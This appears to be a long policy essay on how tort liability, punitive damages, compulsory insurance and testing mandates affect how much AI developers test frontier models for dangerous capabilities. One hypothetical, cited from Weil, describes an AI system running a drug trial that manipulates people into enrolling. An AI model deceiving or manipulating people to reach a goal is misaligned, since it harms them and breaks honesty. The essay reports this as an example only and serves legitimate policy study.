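Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay in full the damages they owe. Shavell modelled the problem in 1986. An injurer with assets y might cause a larger loss, ℓ. As in his general account of accidents, the efficient level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, though, the injurer can't lose more than it owns. If it is risk-neutral, it therefore minimises

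x + p(x)·y

An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would treat one of $30,000.

Under negligence, Shavell assumes that courts set the required level of care at x*. An injurer that takes this much care owes nothing, so it complies if

x* < the lowest possible value of x + p(x)·y

Shavell's first proposition follows from this comparison. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and beyond a certain point its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, the poorest injurers break the rule and take the same care as they would under strict liability. Once injurers have somewhat more assets, their care jumps to x*, the level the rule requires, even though they still couldn't pay for the whole loss and would take too little care under strict liability.

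The small accident in the discussion of ignorance did $100 of harm, and spending $3 on care cut its chance from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, the $3 lowers the injurer's chance of paying by only those five percentage points, so care is worthwhile only if the injurer has at least $60 in assets. Under negligence, the same $3 removes the entire 15% chance of paying, so $20 in assets is enough.

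Limited assets can also lead injurers to take too much care. Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money. If care does cost money, whatever the injurer spends on it is unavailable to victims after an accident that bankrupts the injurer, so victims in effect pay for part of the care. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, credit an earlier paper by Beard with showing that firms may then be too careful. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can happen when care makes accidents less likely, but never when it only makes them smaller.

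The effect could apply to AI developers, because testing mostly makes a disaster less likely, but it would be tiny. The illustrative developer has at most a 1% chance of being ruined (5% × 20%), so victims pay for at most 1% of the testing. This lengthens the testing time that is best for the developer by about half an hour.

### How long a standard would the developer meet?

Suppose a court required a set number of weeks of testing and the developer owed nothing if it complied. Without that standard, the developer would stop testing when its remaining expected payments equaled the cost of 1/k weeks of testing, which is two weeks in the example. Complying would eliminate those payments, so the developer would accept a standard that required up to two weeks more testing than it would otherwise choose.

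| What the illustrative developer would pay after a miss | Testing under strict liability (weeks) | Total social loss | Most useful negligence standard it would meet (weeks) | Total social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of paying, up to $20 billion | 1.35 | $2,578 million | 3.35 | $1,008 million |
| Certain to pay, up to $20 billion | 4.57 | $606 million | 6.57 | $325 million |
| Certain to pay in full | 7.78 | $265 million | 9.56 | $243 million |

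A developer that was certain to pay in full if negligent would accept up to 9.78 weeks of testing, so a court could hold it to the 9.56 weeks that are best for society. A negligence rule can therefore deal with the cost of delay, which strict liability can't. As in Shavell's proposition, the developer wouldn't need the full $100 billion, because assets of about $89 billion would be enough if payment were certain.

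The original developer, with its 20% chance of paying, would ignore such a standard, just as it would ignore a duty to test for too long. Meeting the standard would cost it $488 million, while negligence would cost only $171 million, including expected damages. Requiring the ideal amount of testing would therefore achieve nothing, but a court could cut the social loss by 61% by requiring 3.35 weeks. However, a court is unlikely to lower the standard for a company just because the company couldn't pay for the damage.

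These figures assume that the developer's chance of having to pay is the same under both rules. Strict liability should raise that chance, because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. The chance would have to rise from 20% to 54% for strict liability to produce 3.35 weeks of testing. Whether strict liability could cause an increase that large depends on what else victims have to prove.

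### What a victim would have to prove

Tort law lets people sue those who have injured them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how it already applies to AI developers in the United States. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, so negligence law covers developers even without AI-specific laws.

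The first difficulty is that the person who directly harms the victim is usually a criminal misusing the developer's product. Courts now tend to excuse a company for someone else's misuse of its product only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI developers would find that hard to argue, since they have publicly warned about such misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Courts can also decide that a company had no duty to the victim. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan mentions rulings that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

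The victim also has to connect the harm to a particular model. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. If several models could have helped equally well, the developer can argue that the theft would have happened without its model.

Even a victim who traces an attack to one model has to show that better testing would have prevented it. American civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. Suppose the standard requires 9.56 weeks of testing and the developer tested for 1.35. With the illustrative k of 0.5, the missing 8.2 weeks would have had a 98% chance of finding the danger, so the victim should win. But if the danger was hard to find, with a k of 0.05, the missing weeks would have had only a 34% chance, and the victim would lose even though the developer had tested far too little.

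This also gives the developer some room to test less than the standard requires. If k is 0.5, it takes 1.39 weeks of testing to have an even chance of finding a danger. A developer that fell short of the standard by less than 1.39 weeks could argue that the missing testing would probably have found nothing.

Suppose a victim has to establish a duty, connect the attack to the model, prove carelessness and show that careful testing would have found the danger. With an independent two-in-three chance of proving each, the victim would win about 20% of the time, so a 20% chance of having to pay is not especially low. Strict liability would remove the need to prove the last two, which would raise the chance to 44% and lead the developer to test for 2.9 weeks. Negligence would do better only if the court set its standard between 2.9 and about 3.35 weeks, a very narrow range for a judge or jury who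 doesn't know k to find.

Some losses would probably never reach that stage. Nobody could easily sue over interference in an election, for example, and when a harm is spread over many victims, each may lose too little to justify suing. Ramakrishnan notes that tort law may also restrict claims for purely financial losses, which many cyberattacks cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues say judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or undesirable. Cases can also take years or decades, and most end in a settlement, so developers may wait a long time to learn what courts expect of them.

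### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

Weil, a law professor, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then be strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger.

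Weil objects that courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that had done the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil also thinks that developers understand their systems better than regulators do. If developers have to pay damages whether or not they followed best practice, they have a reason to use that knowledge.

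The teaching model supports him on one point. Courts often use industry custom to decide what is reasonable, and custom may be poor in an industry where everyone is in a hurry. If half a week of testing would satisfy a court, the illustrative developer would do only that. Under strict liability it would test for 1.35 weeks, even with only a 20% chance of having to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that following custom or regulations doesn't guarantee protection, but a jury may still find it persuasive.

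Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability and thinks Weil understates what it can do. A court can find a company negligent for selling a product at all. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions. This disagreement matters less for testing, because a court can plainly ask whether a developer should have spent another week on elicitation.

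His strongest objection to strict liability is that it could make developers of useful models too cautious, because they receive only part of the benefit their models create. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though the model is meant to teach well. Weil replies that if the benefits outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to carry on at about the same pace and pay for the harm. This is true only if they receive most of the benefit, and the earlier estimate that chatbot companies took in about 7% of the value in 2024 suggests that they don't.

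Strict liability could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. That would protect the programming teacher, but courts would have to decide when ordinary skill at finding software flaws becomes abnormally dangerous. Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, and a capability may stop counting as abnormal once many models have it. A legislature could avoid these problems by listing the capabilities itself, though Ramakrishnan doubts that it could define them clearly.

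He also uses Shavell's argument about assets. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion might cause $200 billion of harm. With no precautions the chance is 2%, and the company can choose among three safety programmes:

| Cost of programme | Chance of harm | Company's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
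| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the cheapest programme. A negligence rule could move it to the $50 million one, because complying would cost less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million programme, but his figures don't show that the incentive would be enough. With no precautions, the company expects to pay only 2% × $5 billion = $100 million, so a risk-neutral company would never spend $200 million to escape liability.

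Strict liability therefore looks better for harms that a developer could pay for, because it doesn't require a court to know the right amount of testing. When the harm would bankrupt the company, a well-chosen negligence standard can lead to more testing, but neither rule gets a developer with few assets to test enough. In 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed AI regulation might be premature and that tort law should come first. He has since become less confident in tort law, and now thinks regulation that applies before any harm occurs is urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

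### Charging for near misses

Weil recognises that strict liability can't make a company pay in full for a disaster that bankrupts it, let alone for human extinction. He proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the larger risk it had taken. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The damage is limited, but it shows that the system would deceive people and might have done far worse elsewhere.

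How well punitive damages work depends on how often near misses happen. Weil says that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable harm. If there are only ten, the damages probably couldn't deter developers from taking the most extreme risks.

The method is simplest if every near miss leads to a payment. In the illustrative example, the developer expects to pay $4 billion after a disaster, so the other $96 billion has to come from near misses. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster and courts award damages in one in five, each award has to include an extra $480 million. If there are only ten near misses, each of the two awards has to include an extra $48 billion, which is more than the developer owns. The method needs at least 24 near misses per disaster, and even then a company bankrupted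 by one award can't pay the next.

If liability worked fully, the developer would test for 7.78 weeks, as if it had to pay the whole $100 billion. Liability seems more likely to work fully for hacking, where small attacks are common, than for biological weapons, where the first serious incident might be the catastrophe.

Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen. In the United States, the Constitution limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an extra $480 million would be 48 times the ordinary damages.

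Large awards for small incidents would also give developers a strong reason to hide those incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature could require extra damages from a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harm. This would help only if someone else found out about the harm.

### Lawsuits and legislation

Victims' lawyers have begun to challenge in court how long developers test their models. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. Ramakrishnan reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. It also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. These are allegations, and the case concerns harm to a user,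 not a criminal's attack on an outsider.

To help in such cases, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer, without further proof, that a developer was negligent if its model behaved in a way that would be a serious crime for a person or clearly broke reasonable expectations of safety. This would help less with a missed capability, because a model that writes an attack program for a criminal may be doing just what its user asked.

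California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety protocols. In general, courts treat a breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, so such laws can strengthen liability even if they don't set a required amount of testing. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. The RISE Act, another federal bill from that year, would protect developers who publish information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

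Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional protection can discourage companies from doing more than the law requires. The illustrative developer would test for 3.35 weeks to earn full protection from lawsuits, but no longer.

The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even without proof that they were careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. The directive covers harm to individuals, so after an attack on a hospital, injured patients might have a claim but the hospital wouldn't.

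A manufacturer can usually avoid liability under the directive by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time wasn't enough to discover the defect. This again raises the question of what better testing would have found, but here the developer has to answer it. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

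### Who pays in the end?

A developer that has to pay damages can pass some of the cost on to its customers. Tsoy models an AI provider and the competing firms that use its system. In an extension of the model, if the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees, and everyone's profits and safety investment stay the same.

New liability makes accidents cost the provider more, which gives it and its customers a reason to invest more in safety. But it also makes the whole business less profitable, which leaves less to invest. The first effect is larger if most of the accidents are preventable.

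Higher fees therefore don't cancel the developer's reason to test, since the developer still saves money by preventing accidents. But Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. After a catastrophe, who was liable would matter a great deal, because a small customer might have much less money to compensate the victims than the developer would.

Companies can also arrange their finances so that victims get less. Che and Spier describe New York in the 1990s, when accidents involving taxis and livery cars rose by 41% and many victims couldn't collect the damages they had won. Taxi owners had borrowed against their medallions, licences worth about $275,000 each, and some had split large fleets into companies with two or three medallions apiece. In one of Che and Spier's examples, a taxi company has $200 in cash and a $300 medallion bought with a loan. If it causes a $1,000 accident, the victim gets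 only $200 if the lender has first claim, but all $500 if the victim does.

If the size of the loan is fixed, paying the lender before the victims leads the owner to take more care. The lender takes less risk and charges less interest, so the owner has more to lose in an accident. But if the owner can choose how much to borrow, they borrow too much. Che and Spier would give lenders first claim only up to a set limit and put any further borrowing behind the victims.

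The illustrative developer could do something similar by borrowing $10 billion against its data centres and paying the money out to shareholders. It would then have only $10 billion left to lose. With a 20% chance of paying, its share of the harm would fall to $2 billion, just below the $2.04 billion at which it stops testing altogether. It is uncertain whether real companies would go this far. Che and Spier cite one study that argues large American companies shut down risky operations and hired small firms to do the work instead. Another study found that oil companies brought more of their operations in-house after liability for spills increased.

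Shavell discusses several ways to put more at stake, such as making parent companies liable or threatening the people responsible with prison. Insurance could also supply money, though he finds that companies unable to pay in full have less reason to buy it. A minimum asset requirement would keep out companies that couldn't pay, but also some worthwhile companies that could cover the average harm they cause. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had failed to hire independent evaluators.

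The largest developers have far more than $20 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $325 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2024. A company's owners also stand to lose the profits they expect in future, so a highly valued company may have a strong reason to be careful even if it has little cash to pay victims. If the illustrative developer were worth more than $100 billion to its owners, its assets would no longer limit its liability. With a 20% chance of paying, it would test for 4.57 weeks, and most of the remaining shortfall would exist because it is hard for victims to win.

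Smaller developers would still have too little to lose, and so would the largest developers in the worst cases. At an illustrative $10 million a death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, about 30 times Alphabet's equity in 2024.

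## Would compulsory insurance close the gap?

Most US states require car owners to carry liability insurance, and a law could require the same of AI developers. A developer that couldn't pay $100 billion in damages could probably still pay an insurance premium. Insurance would give victims more money to claim, and the insurer would have a reason to ask how well the developer tests its models. But insurance also protects its buyer from the cost of accidents, which weakens the buyer's reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

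### Why a developer wouldn't choose to insure

Companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause also have little reason to insure against it, as Shavell showed in 1986. In his example, an injurer has $30,000 in assets and could be liable for $100,000. If it buys full cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for damages that it would otherwise have left unpaid. Even if the premium is no higher than the insurer's expected claims, a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no cover. A risk-averse injurer buys none if its assets are below a certain level.

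The illustrative developer, which tests for 1.35 weeks, has a 0.51% chance of having to pay for a disaster. Full cover would cost it $510 million but reduce its expected loss by only $102 million.

A negligence rule further weakens the motive to insure. In Shavell's model, even risk-averse injurers don't buy insurance under this rule, because they can avoid liability by taking enough care. He notes that they might insure if they were unsure how a court would judge their care, and AI developers probably are unsure.

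### What if the law required full cover?

Shavell also considers a law that makes every injurer insure against all the harm it might cause. If the insurer can observe care and sets the premium accordingly, the injurer takes the efficient amount of care. If the insurer can't, the injurer takes no care, because its premium stays the same however careless it is and the insurer pays for every accident. His example is an electric utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may train them less than it would if it were uninsured and had its own $200 million at risk. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of fear that it would make people careless.

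In the AI example, let the law require cover for every judgment up to $100 billion, and leave the chance of having to pay at 20%. After t weeks of testing, the fair premium is

Premium(t) = q × e^(−kt) × 20% × $100 billion

If the premium depends on testing effort in this way, the developer tests for 4.57 weeks. It spends $233 million on testing and delay and pays a premium of $102 million. If the insurer can't observe the testing, the developer does none. The insurer expects this and charges $1 billion.

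The developer would therefore save $665 million if it could prove to the insurer that it had tested for 4.57 weeks, so under a mandate it has a strong reason to let the insurer observe its testing.

The insurer doesn't have to observe testing perfectly. The table shows what happens if testing lowers the premium by less than it lowers expected claims.

| Share of the reduction in claims that the premium reflects (illustrative) | Developer's best effort (weeks) | Total social loss |
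|---|---|---|
| All | 4.57 | $606 million |
| Half | 3.18 | $1,087 million |
| A fifth | 1.35 | $2,578 million |
| A tenth or less | 0 | $5,000 million |

Compulsory full cover therefore increases testing above the 1.35 weeks a developer would do without insurance only if the premium reflects more than a fifth of what testing achieves. If the premium reflects less than that, compulsory cover reduces testing.

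### Insurance or a minimum of assets?

The collapse to zero happens only when the insurer pays from the first dollar. The law often lets companies count their own assets towards the required amount. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that, under this rule, injurers buy just enough cover to make up the shortfall. An accident for which they are liable still costs them everything they own, so they keep most of their reason to be careful even if the insurer cannot see how careful they are. The premium weakens that reason a little because it leaves them with less to lose.

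Under this rule, the illustrative developer would buy a little over $80 billion of cover. If the insurer couldn't observe testing, the premium would be about $420 million, and the developer would test for about seven hours less than it would without insurance. Victims would be much better protected, but the developer would be no more likely to find a dangerous capability.

Shavell compares this rule with a plain minimum asset requirement. If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement, because it makes injurers with modest assets more careful. An asset requirement doesn't change how careful the injurers who meet it are.

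If insurers can't observe how much care people take, either rule may be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does 100 of harm, and care costing 2.49 reduces its chance from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 is barely willing to take care, because it saves them 5% × 50 = 2.50 on average. If they have to spend more than 0.20 on insurance, they have less than 49.80 to lose, so care costs more than it saves.

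In another example, the chance of an accident is 10% however careful people are. The expected harm is 10, so only people who gain more than that should take part. Some gain 15 and others 5. An insurance premium of 10 keeps out those who gain 5, whatever their assets. An asset requirement would have to be at least 50 to do the same, and it would also exclude poorer people who gain 15.

For an AI developer, the corresponding decision is whether to release the model at all. Insurance affects this decision even if the insurer can't observe testing. If full cover costs $1 billion, a developer won't release a model that it expects to earn less than that. An asset requirement of $100 billion would keep the developer in the example out of the market, however safe or useful its model was.

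### What would an insurer need to see?

To make premiums depend on testing effort, an insurer would have to judge how likely the tests were to have missed a dangerous capability. It would need records of how many attempts and tokens each test allowed, along with transcripts of the model's failed attempts, because the number of weeks spent testing wouldn't show how good the tests were. It would also need access to the model before release, with refusals switched off and permission to fine-tune it. Its own testers could then repeat some of the developer's tests and try methods the developer hadn't.

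An insured developer has another reason to prefer poor tests, even though they wouldn't save it much money, since delay is nearly all of its weekly cost. The developer pays to fix any danger the tests find, while the insurer pays for the harm from any they miss. A long but weak test could therefore earn the developer a lower premium with little risk of finding a danger that is expensive to fix. The insurer would have to check the quality of the tests, and might also have to help pay for fixes, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle proposed.

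Insurers can also discourage people from reporting problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls. If staff had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's executives for personal liability. This would give executives a reason to act on such reports, but also a reason to prefer that staff not make them.

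Insurers inspect some complicated technologies closely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and sets premiums partly by an engineering score from those inspections. A nuclear plant runs for decades, but AI developers often release several models a year, so an annual premium could be out of date within months.

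Hindustan Times reports that before selling a policy, AI insurers often use simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors. This gives them some independent knowledge of the technology, but ordinary errors are much easier to measure than a rare dangerous capability. For example, an insurer that knows how often a chatbot gives wrong refunds may not know whether the underlying model can help make a virus.

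### A mandate for a few developers

Trout argues that insurance could make AI developers safer, but only under a carefully designed mandate. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that didn't fund the research. A mandate might bring business to companies like his employer, though he would prefer that developers own the insurer.

His mandate would cover only the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, including biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating. Developers couldn't use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because such an insurer would do little to correct the parent's judgment.

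Trout's first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders that returns any surplus to them. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. If they failed to set one up, the government could force insurance companies to form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Either would have a monopoly on this cover, which Trout considers an advantage because a monopoly keeps more of the benefit of any safety research it pays for. When insurers compete, a rival may use the results of that research to offer cheaper policies.

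A monopoly insurer may also prefer low standards. Since courts often follow industry custom in negligence cases, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce the claims it pays by discouraging better practice. Trout acknowledges this and thinks strict liability would work better with his plan.

If the premium depended on testing effort, $2 billion of cover would raise the amount that the illustrative developer and its insurer together have to lose from $20 billion to $22 billion. The developer's best testing time would rise only from 1.35 weeks to 1.54. The insurer could demand more testing by refusing cover, but another week would save it less than $4 million in expected claims and cost the developer $51 million. An insurer owned by developers would probably find that demand hard to justify.

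The same policy could do much more at a smaller company. A hypothetical developer with $1 billion in assets that loses $5 million for each week of delay would not test without insurance, but would test for 1.83 weeks with $2 billion of cover. Trout also expects insurance to ease the problem of limited assets most at smaller companies. But his narrow mandate would exclude many of them unless it were extended with lower limits.

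He thought in 2025 that a $20 billion judgment could plausibly bankrupt AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing. For a company this rich, $2 billion of cover would add little to what it already has to lose, so a mandate would have to improve testing mainly through expert supervision.

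Trout expects supervision to help with several other problems. Developers may be too optimistic about their own models and spend too little on safety research that also benefits their rivals. A specialized insurer could therefore plausibly do more than its financial stake suggests, but nobody has tried one for AI.

#### The lesson from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff make the opposing case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they use the history of cyber insurance to argue that insurers would find it very hard to tell which AI companies were safer. Premiums would instead depend mostly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products.

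Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but claims across the industry came to only 32.4% of premiums. He adds that insurers can require precautions, such as a second login step, without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk.

Both sides could be right, because an insurer can make money by charging the right premium on average, even if it can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Cyber insurers also kept their losses down by excluding many catastrophic scenarios. Trout concedes that crude premiums may fail to make companies more careful, but argues that they would at least discourage companies from taking on too much risky activity. That is a large concession for testing, because a premium based on revenue might lead a developer to release fewer models but wouldn't give it any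 reason to test them for longer.

Requiring particular precautions looks more promising, but good elicitation is harder to require than a second login step, which is easy to check and does much the same job everywhere. Good elicitation depends on the model and the danger. Trout also finds that insurers handle risks they have recognised far better than ones that haven't occurred to them, and elicitation has to uncover both kinds.

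### Making competitors pay

The US nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance with shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor at the rate set in 2023. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. The Act limits liability to about the total of the two layers, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further damage.

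Every operator therefore has a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. It is hard to say how much safer this has made nuclear power, because government inspectors and licensing rules also restrain operators. The private insurer would cover only a small part of the harm from a major accident, but it still inspects plants. This supports Trout's view that a specialist insurer can supervise an industry without covering the whole loss.

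*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer couldn't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modelled on the funds that US insurance companies must pay into when one of them fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, AI revenue and the size of its models.

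Suppose five developers like the one in the example each have $20 billion. If one caused $100 billion of harm and a court held it liable, the other four would pay $80 billion. The responsible developer would still lose only its own $20 billion, so without pressure from the others it would test for the same 1.35 weeks. Friedman's formula wouldn't change this, because none of the inputs he suggests measures how well a company tests.

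He expects the pressure to come from the other developers, who would want to keep down a risk they now shared. When one developer delays a release by a week, it loses $50 million, but its rivals gain $40 million of that. With another $1 million for testing, the week costs the group only $11 million. If the five could make a binding agreement, they would therefore choose 7.6 weeks of testing for each model. The total social loss per model would be about $270 million, close to the $243 million minimum.

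That agreement would be hard to reach because developers would have to let competitors inspect their unreleased models, and each developer would gain sales by demanding longer tests of its competitors' models than of its own. Friedman thinks competition law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

The scheme also needs a rule for when the others start to pay. The simplest rule would make the responsible company use up everything it has first. Friedman worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or leave its staff and technology to less careful owners. But making the others pay sooner would create moral hazard. If they took over after the first $10 billion, the illustrative developer would expect to pay only 20% × $10 billion = $2 billion for a miss, so it would stop testing. One remedy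 Friedman suggests is to make the developer repay the others later.

### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Cover on this scale wasn't available. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offered a policy covering up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That is about what the illustrative developer loses from one week's delay. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said in an article carried by Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sold it. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks.

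Premiums from small policies also can't pay for much inspection. Trout estimates that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for catastrophic AI risks would cost around 6–10% of the limit each year. At 10%, a $50 million policy would bring in $5 million a year. Even if the insurer spent nothing on claims, that would pay for only five weeks of testing at the illustrative $1 million a week. A $2 billion policy at the same rate would bring in $200 million, enough for a permanent team of testers, but Trout expects few insurers to offer more than about $500 million unless the government stepped in.

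By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and few insurers had done so. Policies written specifically for AI also had gaps. Some excluded "black-box" systems that the customer couldn't explain, which could rule out most advanced models. Others covered only a named model used for a declared purpose. This limit is inconvenient for the customer but could help with testing, because the insurer could assess each new model before covering it.

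RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation was the most common incident, and many of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property. Insurers therefore learn mostly from harms that provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities missed in testing. RAND also identified five ways AI could cause losses in several types of insurance at once. Insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, but if criminals used one model to attack thousands of companies, an insurer might have to pay the developer's damages and many of the victims' claims together.

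Anthropic also warned, in the filing for its stock market listing, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It made the filing public on October 26, 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses put AI frenzy to IPO test*. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But the small policies on sale also suggest that insurers' capacity is limited, and Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025, as CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini* reports from the filing.

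The shortage could be temporary, since cyber insurance was also scarce before a specialist market developed. But Trout estimates that a company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially, so even a mature market would cover only a fifth of the losses in the illustrative disaster.

### The government as the last insurer

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses beyond what companies and private insurers can pay. This would help victims, but its effect on testing would depend on the level of losses at which government coverage began and what developers paid for it.

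If a free backstop covered only losses above the illustrative developer's $20 billion, testing wouldn't change, because the developer already ignores harm it can't pay for. A richer developer, with more than $100 billion in assets, would test for 4.57 weeks if it had to pay for its own disasters, but for only 0.9 weeks if the government covered everything above $16 billion, which is close to the combined size of the two nuclear layers. The total social loss would rise from $606 million to about $3.2 billion. Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little harm, because companies probably stop adding precautions once the possible damages are large enough. In the teaching model they don't stop, because each doubling of the damages adds another 1.39 weeks of testing.

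A company may also take less care if it merely expects to be rescued, which Trout calls charity hazard. He particularly criticizes national compensation funds that charge everyone in an industry a fixed rate, such as the US oil spill fund, whose main income is a tax on each barrel. Paying into such a fund gives a company no reason to be more careful unless strict regulation accompanies it.

The government could instead charge each developer a premium based on its risk, which would work like a tax on expected harm. The premium could include harm for which victims would never manage to sue, which a private insurer has no reason to count. In the illustrative example, the developer would test for 7.78 weeks if the premium covered all of the expected harm and was adjusted to testing effort. Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help set the premium,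 but says they need considerable work first. Without a reliable way to measure testing, the government, like a private insurer, could not give the developer a reason to test for longer.

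## Would a legal minimum of testing effort work?

An effort floor is a law that sets the minimum amount of elicitation a developer must do before it releases a model. If the law required 9.56 weeks, and the illustrative developer tested well for that long and fixed what it found, the total social loss would fall from $2,578 million to its minimum of $243 million. This would be true however few assets the developer had and however hard it was for victims to win in court. But a regulator has to choose the number of weeks, check that the testing was done well, and decide what happens when the testing finds a dangerous capability.

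### Charging for harm or requiring a test

The closest economic theory for AI is in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025). In the paper's model, a single developer has built an AI system that N households might buy. Its use may harm everyone, buyers or not, and nobody knows by how much. The developer can first sell it to a few people and see what happens, then sell it to everyone or withdraw it.

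Let u be what the system is worth to a buyer, and D the expected harm that one more user does to each person. Without regulation, the developer counts only the harm it suffers, so it releases the system if u is at least D. A release benefits society only if u is at least (N + 1) × D, which counts the harm to all N households and the developer. With a million households and a u of $100 (illustrative figures), the developer releases the system if D is at most $100, but the release benefits society only if D is below about a hundredth of a cent.

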